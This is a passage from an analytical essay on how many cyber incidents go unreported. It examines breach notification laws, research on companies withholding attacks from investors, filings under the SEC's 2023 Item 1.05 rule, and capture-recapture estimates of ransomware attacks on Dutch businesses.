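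They then fitted a Bayesian multilevel model, which gives each state and each year its own baseline but pulls these baselines towards a common average. This limits the influence of noise in any one state. In this model, passing a law raised the number of known breaches by 11%, give or take 12 percentage points, so the effect could be zero. Publication by the attorney general raised it by a further 28%, also give or take 12 points. This supports the earlier finding about publication but suggests a smaller effect than 43%.

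The two estimates imply a count ratio of about 1.11 × 1.28, or 1.42, for a state that goes from no law to a law with published notices, which puts the floor for the hidden share at 30%. The true effect of a first law is probably larger, because states without a law could still be affected by laws elsewhere. Bisogni and Asghari calculate that states with notification laws already contained about a third of US firms in 2005 and 84% by 2008. A large company that had set up a notification procedure for California might use it everywhere, in which case a later law in another state would change little.

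Bisogni and Asghari switched data sources in 2013, from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list to the Identity Theft Resource Center's, which weakens their study. They say the two lists' totals for the earlier years differed by only about 5%, but the Center's list for 2014 was more than twice as long. The yearly baselines can account for a nationwide jump in the count when the list changed, but not for a jump concentrated in the states whose letters the Center was collecting, so some of the 28% may come from the switch. According to the study, the number of states publishing letters rose from three in 2010 to nine in 2017. It had reached ten by 2019.

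Research on whether the laws reduce breaches gives no reason to expect a large effect from enactment alone. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* compared states before and after a law was in place and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But it also counted reported breaches, so it can't rule out a real decrease.

The provisions that make breaches public may not be the ones that protect consumers. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared identity theft reports since 2000 in each state that adopted a provision with those in a weighted combination of states that had not. Requiring firms to notify state regulators reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. In the 2017 study, however, notifying an attorney general who did not publish the notices had almost no effect on the public count of breaches. Bisogni and Asghari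 found no clear effect of publication on identity theft.

Kesari also found that laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4%. This may be because frequent warnings about minor breaches led people to ignore the serious ones, or because the notices prompted more victims to report thefts.

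## What listed companies withheld before the 2023 SEC rule

State notification laws did little for investors when a costly attack exposed no personal data. Until the SEC's rule took effect in December 2023, companies mostly used their own judgement about whether to tell investors about such an attack.

### Guidance without a form or a deadline

The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) came from the agency's staff and did not have the force of a rule. The staff acknowledged that no existing disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned cyber incidents, but said general duties could still apply. For example, if a company had suffered a material malware attack that compromised customer data, warning investors that such attacks might happen probably wasn't enough, and the company might have to describe the attack itself.

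Seven years later, the commissioners issued their own guidance, which encouraged companies to report material incidents promptly on Form 8-K (SEC, 2018). The form had no item for cyber incidents, but companies could use Item 8.01, the optional item for other events. The guidance set no deadline in days. A company could take time to work out what an incident meant, although a continuing investigation did not by itself justify silence. No single fact determined materiality, which depended on the information compromised, the effect on operations and the possible harm to the company's reputation and finances.

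Although the duty was compulsory in principle, it was therefore close to voluntary in practice. A company that judged an attack immaterial removed it from both the public count and *N*, the number of incidents that meet the definition.

Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, checked how often companies reported breaches on Form 8-K. In *Data Appendix / Methodology* (2018), he took the breaches at US listed companies from the Identity Theft Resource Center's list for 2017, leaving out those known to involve fewer than 1,000 records. Companies filed an 8-K within a year for only four of the remaining 82. In the accompanying speech, *Corporate Governance* (2018), Jackson said that in more than 97% of cases companies had chosen not to file, but 78 out of 82 is 95%.

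He accepted that not all of these breaches were material, and most probably weren't. The number of exposed records is known for 35 of them. In 32 of those it was 50,000 or fewer, at companies as large as Boeing and Wells Fargo. Of the three companies with larger breaches, Equifax and the restaurant chain Sonic mentioned theirs in an 8-K and GameStop did not. Sonic's disclosure was one paragraph in a results announcement, more than two weeks after the press reported the breach. All 82 breaches were already public through state notices or the media, so the 95% is not an estimate of how many attacks companies hid.

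### Sorting attacks by who revealed them

To study hidden attacks, researchers need cases that a company tried to keep quiet and outsiders later exposed. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015, from a commercial database and a public one. They checked when each company had learned of the attack and who had revealed it, and sorted the attacks into three groups:

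- **Disclosed:** the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
- **Withheld:** the company had known for at least two days without disclosing the attack when an outsider discovered it. Target, for example, confirmed the theft of 40 million customers' card details only after others had found it.
- **Immaterial:** an outsider discovered the attack and the company said it had caused no material damage. In 30 of these cases the company simply ignored the reports, which the researchers treated as the same answer.

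The table shows how each group's shares moved relative to the market from the day before investors learned of the attack. It also gives the average score on a severity index from 0 to 10, devised by the security company Gemalto. The index reflects the type of data, the number of records, the source of the breach and whether the hackers used what they stole.

| Group | Attacks | Severity | Price change to 3 trading days after | Price change to 30 trading days after |
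|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 143 | 4.32 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld | 47 | 4.92 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | 86 | 3.08 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls in share price after withheld attacks are statistically significant. Earlier studies often found that breaches barely affect share prices. Amir and colleagues argue that this is because those studies relied mainly on attacks that companies had chosen to disclose.

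### From price falls to a 40% threshold

Amir and colleagues explain the pattern with Dye's 1985 model of corporate disclosure. Investors don't know whether a silent company is hiding an attack, so they discount its share price by the probability that it is, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager who knows of an attack therefore has reason to disclose it if the actual loss is smaller than this discount, and to stay silent if the loss is larger.

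Suppose investors see a 40% chance that a company is hiding an attack, and hidden attacks cost 3.5% of a company's value on average. Investors will then value a silent company 1.4% lower. A manager will therefore disclose an attack that cost 1% but hide one that cost 5%. This is why the model predicts that companies withhold the worst attacks.

At the dividing line, the loss from disclosing equals the discount for silence, so

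$$\text{probability of a hidden attack} = \frac{\text{largest loss that managers disclose}}{\text{average loss that managers withhold}}$$

Amir and colleagues take the average withheld loss to be 3.56%, the fall after outsiders exposed an attack. They cannot observe the largest loss that managers would disclose, so they estimate it from the average disclosed loss, 0.72%. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, the maximum is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%, so they conclude that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred.

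Without the assumption of an even spread, the dividing line must still be at least as high as the average disclosed loss, which gives a minimum of 20%. Other measures of loss give higher figures. In the next table, the first three results come from the paper, and the other four apply its formula to the returns it reports under different risk adjustments.

| Measure of loss | Disclosed | Withheld | Implied probability |
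|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, 30 days | 0.72% | 3.56% | 40% |
| Share price, 3 days | 0.33% | 1.47% | 45% |
| Damage reported by the companies | 0.62% | 1.81% | 69% |
| 30 days, adjusted for company size | 1.04% | 2.98% | 70% |
| 3 days, adjusted for company size | 0.56% | 1.32% | 85% |
| 30 days, adjusted for size, valuation and price trend | 0.46% | 2.35% | 39% |
| 3 days, adjusted for size, valuation and price trend | 0.36% | 1.17% | 62% |

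So the 40% is near the bottom of a wide range. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the true average fall after a disclosed attack could be zero, which would make the implied probability zero too. The paper reports that the estimate is clearly above zero, but its main test treats the 40% as a share of 143 yes-or-no cases, which ignores the noise in share prices. Resampling the returns reportedly gave a similar result, which is hard to reconcile with a disclosed fall that can't be distinguished from zero.

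Amir and colleagues also calculate that the probability rises from 54% for the mildest attacks to nearly 100% for the most severe. They calculate the price fall for withheld attacks by adding the price effect of disclosing to the price effect of withholding, although no attack belongs to both groups. Using the withholding effect alone gives an impossible probability of 117% for the most severe attacks.

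The timing is also puzzling. Amir and colleagues found that share prices rose by 1% relative to the market between ten and two days before investors learned of the attack. If investors had seen a 40% chance of a hidden attack, prices should have fallen by about 1.4% before any announcement. Perhaps investors became suspicious only at the last moment, since the disclosed group includes companies that announced the attack just as outsiders found it. Otherwise, the 40% figure doesn't describe what investors believed.

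### Why the threshold is not a hidden share

The 40% is the probability that a silent company under suspicion is hiding an attack, so even an exact figure would not give the share of attacks that companies hide. That share also depends on how many attacks are disclosed. Suppose 40 out of 100 such companies are hiding one attack each. If ten other companies have each disclosed one attack, 40 of the 50 attacks are hidden, or 80%. If 60 others have each disclosed one, the hidden share is 40%.

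The 40% threshold refers to how likely investors think an attack is, not to the share of silent listed companies that were concealing one. Amir and colleagues believe that investors usually have little reason to suspect an attack, so most companies are far below the threshold and do better by saying nothing. They infer from these incentives that voluntary disclosure is rare, but this inference provides no estimate of how many attacks were hidden.

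The sample can't give that number either. Companies withheld 47 of the 190 attacks in the disclosed and withheld groups, or 25%, but all 47 eventually came to light. Attacks that stayed hidden are missing from both the 47 and the 190.

The paper's closest approximation to a count is a comparison with Verizon's annual breach reports, which pool incidents from more than 70 organisations and mostly leave the victims unnamed. About 38% of the breaches that Verizon recorded in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, which puts the average near 5%. But Verizon's totals probably include many unlisted companies and incidents too small to matter to investors, so it would be wrong to treat the other 95% as material attacks that listed companies hid.

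### Whether the withheld attacks were really worse

The larger price falls for withheld attacks might reflect punishment for concealment rather than greater damage. The severity index, which doesn't depend on share prices, is also higher for withheld attacks, at 4.92 against 4.32 for disclosed ones, but the difference is significant only at the 9% level. The companies' own damage figures show a bigger difference, averaging 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones. However, only 13 withheld and 19 disclosed attacks have such a figure, and a few very costly attacks account for most of the gap. The medians are much closer, at 0.27% and 0.13%.

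Investors probably punished concealment to some extent. After allowing for the reported damage, Amir and colleagues found that withheld attacks were still associated with a further fall of 2.3 percentage points within three days, significant at the 8% level. If part of the fall is a penalty, the price method overstates the damage from withheld attacks, which makes the implied probability too low. The version based on reported damage avoids this problem and gives a probability of 69%.

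Amir and colleagues also tried to isolate the share-price penalty for withholding an attack by using the company's state of incorporation. Companies incorporated in states that required notice to the attorney general withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for other companies. The resulting estimates imply that withholding raises the share price by 20 percentage points over three days, or lowers it by 12 over thirty days. They conclude that concealment has no negative effect of its own, but the estimates are too far apart to be conclusive.

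A company's place of incorporation is also a poor guide to which laws apply, because notification duties generally depend on where the affected people live, as they did for ChoicePoint. Amir and colleagues argue that a state does not gain jurisdiction over a company just because people there can visit its website, but many listed companies also have customers in other states.

A harder problem is that outsiders may find severe attacks more easily. If so, the 47 exposed attacks would be more severe than the hidden ones. For example, customers notice when thieves empty their accounts, while a quiet theft of design documents may never surface. Amir and colleagues' results barely changed when they corrected for differences between industries in how often attacks become known, but that correction doesn't account for differences in severity within an industry.

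Attacks that an outsider found and the company called immaterial went into a separate group, which shows that outsiders do find minor attacks. But minor attacks that companies announced themselves apparently stayed in the disclosed group, so the method removed minor cases from only one side of the comparison.

Together, the withheld and immaterial attacks, which outsiders found, have an average severity of 3.7, below the 4.3 for disclosed attacks. Share prices fell by an average of 0.6% over thirty days, almost the same as for disclosed attacks. The finding that companies withhold their most severe attacks therefore depends on keeping the withheld and immaterial groups separate. There is a good reason to do so, since companies had no duty to tell investors about immaterial attacks and may not have known about some of them.

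It also depends on the companies' own word. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, says that immateriality is the most common reason companies give for silence, but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits. However, share prices did not fall on average for the companies that called their attacks immaterial, so most of them were probably telling the truth.

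The finding that withheld attacks were more severe on average than disclosed ones is therefore plausible but not well established. If it is right, a list of disclosed attacks misses a larger share of the total harm than of the total number of attacks.

### Managers' incentives and insider sales

Companies were more likely to withhold cyber incidents when fewer stock analysts followed them. Those that withheld had an average of 10 analysts, compared with 14 for those that disclosed. The companies that withheld had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls.

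Executives' financial stakes in their companies seem to have mattered as well. Companies whose top executives held above-median stock and options relative to their salaries withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. In the first group, withheld attacks were also more severe on average than disclosed ones (5.5 versus 4.6). At the other companies, withheld and disclosed attacks were almost equally severe.

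These executives could also sell shares before the news came out. The SEC warned in its 2018 guidance that trading on knowledge of an undisclosed attack could be illegal. Equifax's former chief information officer sold nearly $1 million of shares about a week before the company announced its 2017 breach, according to *Insider Trading and Disclosure*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Amir, Levi and Livne summarising a later study.

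That study covers 192 attacks on 120 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. The companies disclosed 101 of the attacks, withheld 33 and called 58 immaterial. At companies that withheld an attack, insiders sold more shares in the 20 days before it became known than they had two to four months earlier. Insiders' trading at the other companies hardly changed. The sellers were top officers, who were more likely to know about the attack and to influence the decision to disclose it. Net selling also increased in the month after managers learned of a withheld attack.

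The officers' share sales are useful evidence of severity because they came before investors could punish anyone for concealment. The officers apparently expected the attacks themselves to hurt the share price. However, this evidence is not independent of the earlier study, since both cover the same years and classify attacks the same way. It also leaves out withheld attacks that nobody found, and officers may have been most eager to sell when they expected an attack to become public.

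The researchers then compared companies that had a clear duty to report to a state attorney general with those whose managers had more discretion. Managers with the clear duty were less likely to withhold an attack and trade on it. Amir and colleagues suggest that a legal duty to report marks a breach as significant, which makes it harder to defend selling shares before the announcement. But this study also used the state of incorporation to decide which companies had the duty. Some companies in the discretionary group must have had to notify attorneys general in other states, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate attacks that companies had to report from those they could choose to report.

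## What the SEC's 2023 rule brought out

Since 18 December 2023, listed companies have had to report a cyber incident to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC gave smaller companies extra time to prepare. In 2024, the first full year, 24 companies reported an incident under the new item, about an eighth of the number of filings the SEC had expected.

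### From discovery to filing

The four days start when the company decides that an attack is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. If a company finds an intruder on a Monday and decides on Thursday of the next week that the incident is material, it has until the following Wednesday to file. Companies may investigate first, but they must not delay the decision unreasonably, according to *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the first year of filings.

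Materiality is still a matter of judgement, as it was under the 2018 guidance. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* notes that the agency's enforcement cases have relied more on factors like reputation than on lost revenue or a falling share price, so companies can't be confident that the SEC would agree with their judgement. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that related intrusions count as a single incident. A series of small attacks can therefore require a filing even if none would on its own.

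The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must file an amendment within four business days of finding out. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, filed on 15 December 2023, just before the rule took effect. It wrote that it did not yet know the full scope of its attack or whether the financial effect was likely to be material. On 5 January, SEC staff asked it to describe all material impacts, such as those on vendor relationships and reputation. V.F.'s amendment of 18 January gave more detail about the attack but disclosed no further material impact. Half of the 26 companies that Debevoise reviewed had filed an amendment.

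The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, and the average was 7.9. Some companies clearly filed before they knew whether the incident was material. These figures leave out companies that investigated an incident and decided not to file, so they don't measure how long such decisions take.

The rule brought out incidents that state notification laws would probably have missed. Of the 26 companies, 20 reported that attackers had accessed or stolen data, and six reported no such access. Seventeen reported disruption to their operations, and none reported paying a ransom.

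A company can delay its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Requesting a delay does not extend the deadline, as the consulting firm Protiviti points out, so the Attorney General has to decide before the four days are up. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner who voted against the rule, thought companies would find it very hard to get a decision in time. She also objected that a successful request delays the filing by only thirty days and that the rule makes extensions difficult.

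About a year after the rule took effect, only one company had disclosed asking for a delay, according to NYU's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*. Others may have asked but not yet disclosed the incident. Unless many did, delays explain little of the low count.

### Filings compared with the forecast

The SEC expected 200 Item 1.05 filings a year, or about one for every 37 of the roughly 7,300 companies that use its domestic forms. It also expected 20 reports a year from foreign companies on Form 6-K. The agency needed a number to estimate the hours of paperwork, at nine per filing, so the 200 may have been little more than a round guess.

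The filings came in slowly. Six companies had filed when a law firm wrote the summary that Dissent reproduced on 23 February in *An Update on the SEC's Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2024). Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) counted 11 companies by 28 March. The total reached 26 by the end of the year, according to Debevoise and to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*.

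edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a data vendor's list of every Item 1.05 filing up to 15 June 2026, agrees with these counts. The vendor advertises 71 incidents, but that is the number of filings, including amendments. Sorting the entries by company gives the following totals.

| Period | Companies appearing for the first time | Follow-up filings | All filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–31 December 2023 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
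| 2024 | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| 2025 | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| 1 January–15 June 2026 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 49 | 22 | 71 |

No company on the list appears to have reported two separate incidents, so the number of companies roughly equals the number of incidents. The vendor's own total is 48 companies, probably because Stryker appears only with an amendment.

The number of new companies reporting incidents was 12% of the forecast in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Even counting every amendment as a filing raises those figures to only 19% and just under 10%. About one in 300 companies that file on the SEC's domestic forms reported an incident under Item 1.05 in 2024, and about one in 520 did in 2025.

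A lower total comes from compliancehub.wiki (2026), which reports that Debevoise's tracker showed 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 by 21 May 2026. It presents both figures as totals since December 2023. The 29 can't cover that whole period, because Debevoise had already counted 26 by the end of 2024 and 14 more companies filed in 2025. It may cover the two years since 21 May 2024, when the SEC's staff issued a statement about Item 1.05. Exactly 29 companies on the edgar.tools list made their first full filing in those two years, though that could be a coincidence.

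### The move to Item 8.01

In the first months, many companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they said had no material impact, or whose impact they had not yet assessed. This made it hard for investors to tell which incidents mattered. On 21 May 2024, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, Erik Gerding, published a statement encouraging companies to report such incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01. If a company later decided the incident was material, it would have four business days to file under Item 1.05. A company that knew an incident was material but had not yet determined its impact should still use Item 1.05 and add the impact later.

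Debevoise counted the companies using each item before and after the statement, up to the end of 2024.

| | Before the statement | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies whose first filing identified a material impact | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

After the statement, fewer companies used Item 1.05, mostly because they chose Item 8.01 instead, not because they became less willing to disclose incidents. About 4.5 companies a month disclosed an incident under either item before the statement, and about 4.6 a month did so afterwards. These figures count each company once, including three that filed first under Item 8.01 and then under Item 1.05 after the statement.

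The statement also changed what an Item 1.05 filing meant. Only 12% of the companies that filed before it identified a material impact in their first filing, compared with 56% of those that filed after. The early Item 1.05 count therefore included many disclosures that were in fact voluntary. A researcher comparing early 2024 with 2025 could mistake this change in labelling for a fall in serious attacks.

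The number of material impacts also depends on the standard used to count them. JD Supra found that only the last of the 26 initial filings reported a material impact on both operations and financial condition. Some earlier filings had reported an effect limited to the quarter. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) cites a report that fewer than 10% of disclosed incidents included a description of material impact. Debevoise counted more generously and found nine of the 26 companies, or 35%, including two that identified an impact in an amendment.

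Between 24 May and 26 July, SEC staff followed the statement with 14 letters to companies that had used Item 1.05. One went to AT&T, which had reported on 12 July that hackers had stolen call and text-message records for nearly all its customers. AT&T had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to have a material effect on its finances, and the staff asked why it had used Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose. The staff disagreed. Under their reading, a company that files under Item 1.05 must also be able to say what the material impact is or is likely to be.

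Item 8.01 has no such requirement. Levi Strauss used it on 7 August 2026 to report that someone had tricked their way into three employees' computers, according to *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, an automated summary of SEC filings. Companies that choose to file must still be accurate. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar reported an attack under Item 8.01 and wrote that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customer data, including Social Security numbers. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case in December 2024, without admitting or denying the findings.

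Counts of cyber incidents under Item 8.01 are less certain than those under Item 1.05, because companies use Item 8.01 for all kinds of events and someone has to pick out the cyber incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 15 companies under Item 1.05 from April 2024 to February 2025, which matches the edgar.tools list. But it found 26 under Item 8.01, fewer than the 28 that Debevoise had counted for a shorter period.

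### Why so few companies filed

In February 2025, Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) observed that companies had made far fewer filings than the growing threat of ransomware might suggest. The gap between 24 companies and 200 expected filings does not measure concealment, because the forecast was not a count of material incidents and may have been much too high.

Lists of publicly known attacks on listed companies are also short. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matched two databases of cyber incidents to companies' financial filings. Its final sample averages 47 attacks a year from 2020 to 2024, with 42 in 2024. The sample includes only 338 of the 484 incidents first identified, because some companies had too few financial filings or no similar company for comparison. If the dropped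 incidents were spread evenly over the years, the average would be about 67. Even if all 67 were material, they would be only a third of the SEC's forecast.

Ransomware data show a similar pattern. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) started with 946 ransomware incidents recorded between 2018 and 2021. Removing duplicates and victims that don't file annual reports with the SEC, such as private companies and non-profits, left 61 listed US companies, or about 15 a year.

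Neither list is complete. Both omit attacks that nobody disclosed, and the first has only 30 attacks for 2021, when public companies disclosed 188 breaches, according to the SEC's release. Still, a forecast of 200 material incidents was well above the number of attacks that researchers could find in public sources, so most of the shortfall need not be due to companies breaking the rule.

Another explanation is that most attacks on large companies are too small to matter to their investors. Board Cybersecurity's *Cybersecurity Incident Reports* includes four incidents that became public around the start of the rule without an 8-K:

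| Company | Date reported | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 16 December 2023 | Exposure of customer contact details and account metadata |
| Comcast | 18 December 2023 | Breach affecting more than 35.8 million customers |
| Roku | 8 March 2024 | Breach affecting 15,363 customers |
| AT&T | 9 March 2024 | Breach from 2019 affecting 73 million current or former customers |

The Roku breach was probably minor for a company of its size, but the others are harder to judge. A breach affecting 35.8 million people is serious for them, yet it may cost a company as large as Comcast very little relative to its profits. AT&T filed no Form 8-K about the 73 million customers in March, but four months later it filed one under Item 1.05 about the stolen call records. The number of people affected evidently didn't determine whether it filed.

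Companies may also be taking too narrow a view of materiality. Mutallimov and colleagues compared companies that suffered a publicly known attack with similar companies that had not, from a year before the attack to a year after it. They found that the attacks led, on average, to lasting increases in spending and lower earnings, and that companies' written disclosures did not fully reflect these costs. This suggests that some attacks matter more than companies acknowledge. We can't tell how many from an average, because a few very costly attacks could account for much of it.

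Companies that are unsure whether an incident is material have a financial reason not to file. The edgar.tools list gives a five-day share price change for 35 companies' first filings. The change is negative for 26 of them, with a median of −3.8%. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, also found that share prices fell on average after Item 1.05 filings, and fell further at smaller companies. Small companies therefore have more to lose by filing, but an attack of a given cost is also more likely to be material to them. If they are filing less often than they should, the Item 1.05 count is missing some of the incidents that investors most need to know about.

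By the end of 2024, only three of the 34 companies that had used Item 8.01 had later filed under Item 1.05. The other 31 incidents may have been immaterial, or some companies may never have reached a decision that would have triggered the filing deadline. The SEC could test this by investigating individual cases, but compliancehub.wiki reports that, by May 2026, the agency had not brought an enforcement action over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing.

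NYU notes that companies have also disclosed incidents under Item 7.01, which covers information that a company must not give to only some investors, and in quarterly and annual reports without filing an 8-K. These incidents are public, but a count of Item 1.05 filings misses them.

Annual reports are a patchy substitute. Adams and Moore found that 75% of the 61 ransomware victims they studied mentioned ransomware at least once in their annual reports from 2018 to 2023. Only 59% mentioned it when describing actual damage, and some mentioned it only as a risk. Others may have described the attack without using the word, since 87% of the companies with a report for the year of the attack discussed damage from some cyber incident. Most of these reports predate Item 1.05, but they show that searching annual reports for a particular term can miss many attacks that outsiders already know about.

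The evidence is clearest for two of these explanations, that the forecast was inflated and that companies used other channels. The evidence that companies judge materiality too narrowly is indirect, and it can't be used to estimate how many material incidents they have left out.

### Whether the rule changed disclosure

Although the count was low, companies became more likely to report a breach on Form 8-K after the rule, according to Bell's doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026). Companies file 8-Ks sooner after discovering a breach than they make other kinds of disclosure, so investors learned of breaches much faster. The first 8-K about an incident became shorter and less specific, but more likely to discuss materiality and to have a follow-up.

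Some of the increase could reflect more serious attacks or growing pressure from investors. To rule this out, a study would need similar companies that the rule did not cover, but nearly all listed companies came under it within a short time. Smaller companies came under the rule later, which offers a possible comparison, but with so few filings the result would be very uncertain.

The published counts are also weak evidence of how many incidents companies had been hiding. Debevoise's figures imply that about 57 companies disclosed incidents under the two items combined between December 2023 and the end of 2024, while Jackson found an 8-K for four breaches from 2017. That is a ratio of about 14, but the counts aren't comparable because Jackson looked only at breaches on one list of exposed personal data, and the later figure covers cyber incidents of any kind.

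### The dispute over keeping the rule

The SEC's commissioners disagreed about Item 1.05 from the start. Peirce and another commissioner, Mark Uyeda, voted against the rule. Peirce argued that the agency had dismissed conflicts with other state and federal laws. For example, the rule has an exception for certain companies with duties to the Federal Communications Commission, but none for breaches of private health information. According to Debevoise, the two commissioners questioned whether Item 1.05 disclosures were effective in an October 2024 dissent from settlements with four technology companies.

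The filings partly support the critics. In many early filings, companies told investors that an incident had happened but not whether it mattered, and Bell found that the first reports had become less specific. Industry groups had also warned that early disclosure could help attackers, but the few filings provide little evidence either way.

The SEC justified the rule by arguing that investors needed prompt disclosures they could compare across companies. Bell's results support this argument on speed. She also found that share prices reacted more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, after allowing for incident severity. This suggests that the filings contained useful information or made it easier for investors to find.

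The SEC has so far kept the rule, despite the petition to rescind it. Around the start of 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* reported that the agency had not rolled it back, though lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement under its new chair, Paul Atkins. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in June.

If the SEC did rescind it, companies could still report incidents under Item 8.01, and the general duty not to mislead investors would remain. But compliancehub.wiki suggests that some companies file early under Item 8.01 to avoid being accused of missing the Item 1.05 deadline. Without that deadline, they would have less reason to file at all, so the current number of Item 8.01 reports is a poor guide to what companies would disclose if reporting were voluntary.

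## Estimating incidents that were never reported

Nobody can directly count the incidents that organisations kept to themselves, but if two separate lists each include some of the incidents, the overlap between them gives an idea of how many both missed. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals. The biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

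### How overlapping lists reveal missing cases

In an invented example, the police know of 200 ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. A firm that helps victims recover knows of 100, and 40 attacks are on both lists. The police therefore know of 40% of the firm's cases. If they know of the same share of all attacks, their 200 cases are 40% of the total, and the total is 500. For lists of sizes *a* and *b* with *m* cases in common, the formula is

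$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{200 \times 100}{40} = 500$$

The two lists contain 260 different attacks, so an estimated 240 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. Suppose there really are 500 attacks, but the recovery firm urges its clients to call the police, and the overlap rises to 80. The formula then gives 250, half the true number. If clients hire the firm because they want to avoid the police, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimate would be 2,000.

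Lists can also be linked even if their compilers have no contact. Suppose 100 of the 500 attacks are severe, and each list includes 80% of the severe attacks but only 10% of the 400 minor ones. Each list then has 120 attacks, with an expected overlap of 68, so the formula gives about 212 instead of 500. Applied separately to severe and minor attacks, it gives the correct totals of 100 and 400. Researchers therefore split the data by characteristics that affect reporting, such as company size.

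A third list lets researchers test whether the first two are linked. Suppose criminals publish the names of 100 victims, of whom 40 are on the police list and 20 are on the recovery firm's. If the two lists were unrelated, about eight of the 100 would be on both. If 16 are, the lists are linked, and a statistical model can adjust for that. The estimate still depends on the assumption that the link is equally strong among victims the criminals didn't name. The model also can't detect a factor that keeps an attack off all three lists, such as a victim paying the ransom quickly and restoring its own systems.

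The method therefore needs several lists from separate sources, which researchers don't have for incidents at AI developers. For ransomware they do.

### Ransomware against Dutch businesses

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of attacks on businesses in the Netherlands. The abstract gives the period as 2019 to 2023, but the data end in December 2022. The first list came from police reports and the second from the country's leading incident-response firm, which by one estimate handled about 54% of Dutch ransomware cases. The third came from leak pages, websites where ransomware groups post the names or data of victims who haven't paid.

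The researchers matched attacks by company name, size and timing, and found 477 distinct attacks. Large companies had more than 250 employees, medium ones 51 to 250, and small ones 50 or fewer.

| Where the attack appeared | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Incident-response firm only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak page only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and incident-response firm | 8 | 13 | 4 |
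| Police and leak page | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Incident-response firm and leak page | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 88 | 332 |

They then compared several log-linear models, which predict the number of attacks in each cell of a table like this one, including the empty cell for attacks that appear on no list. The model they chose lets each list's coverage vary with company size. It allows for a link between hiring the firm and going to the police, and between hiring the firm and appearing on the leak pages, but assumes no direct link between police reports and leak pages. The published results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

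| Company size | Seen on any list | Estimated as unseen | Published total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57 | 81 (55–123) | 138 | 41% |
| Medium | 88 | 131 (98–190) | 219 | 40% |
| Small | 332 | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 2,705 | 12% |

Meurs and colleagues regard the estimate for small companies as unreliable. The 41% and 40% are the shares of attacks seen on any of the three lists, although the abstract describes them as the shares reported to the police. The police had 48 of the attacks on large companies and 75 of those on medium ones, which is 35% and 34% of the published totals.

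### An apparent double count

The published totals seem to count the observed attacks twice. One of the paper's simpler models makes this easy to check, because it assumes that, for companies of a given size, being on the police list is unrelated to being on the other two. Of the 27 large-company attacks that the firm or a leak page revealed, two-thirds (18) were also on the police list. The police list had another 30 attacks that were on neither of the other lists. If the police also recorded two-thirds of the attacks that neither the firm nor a leak page revealed, 15 attacks are missing from all three lists. Adding the 57 observed attacks gives a total of 72.

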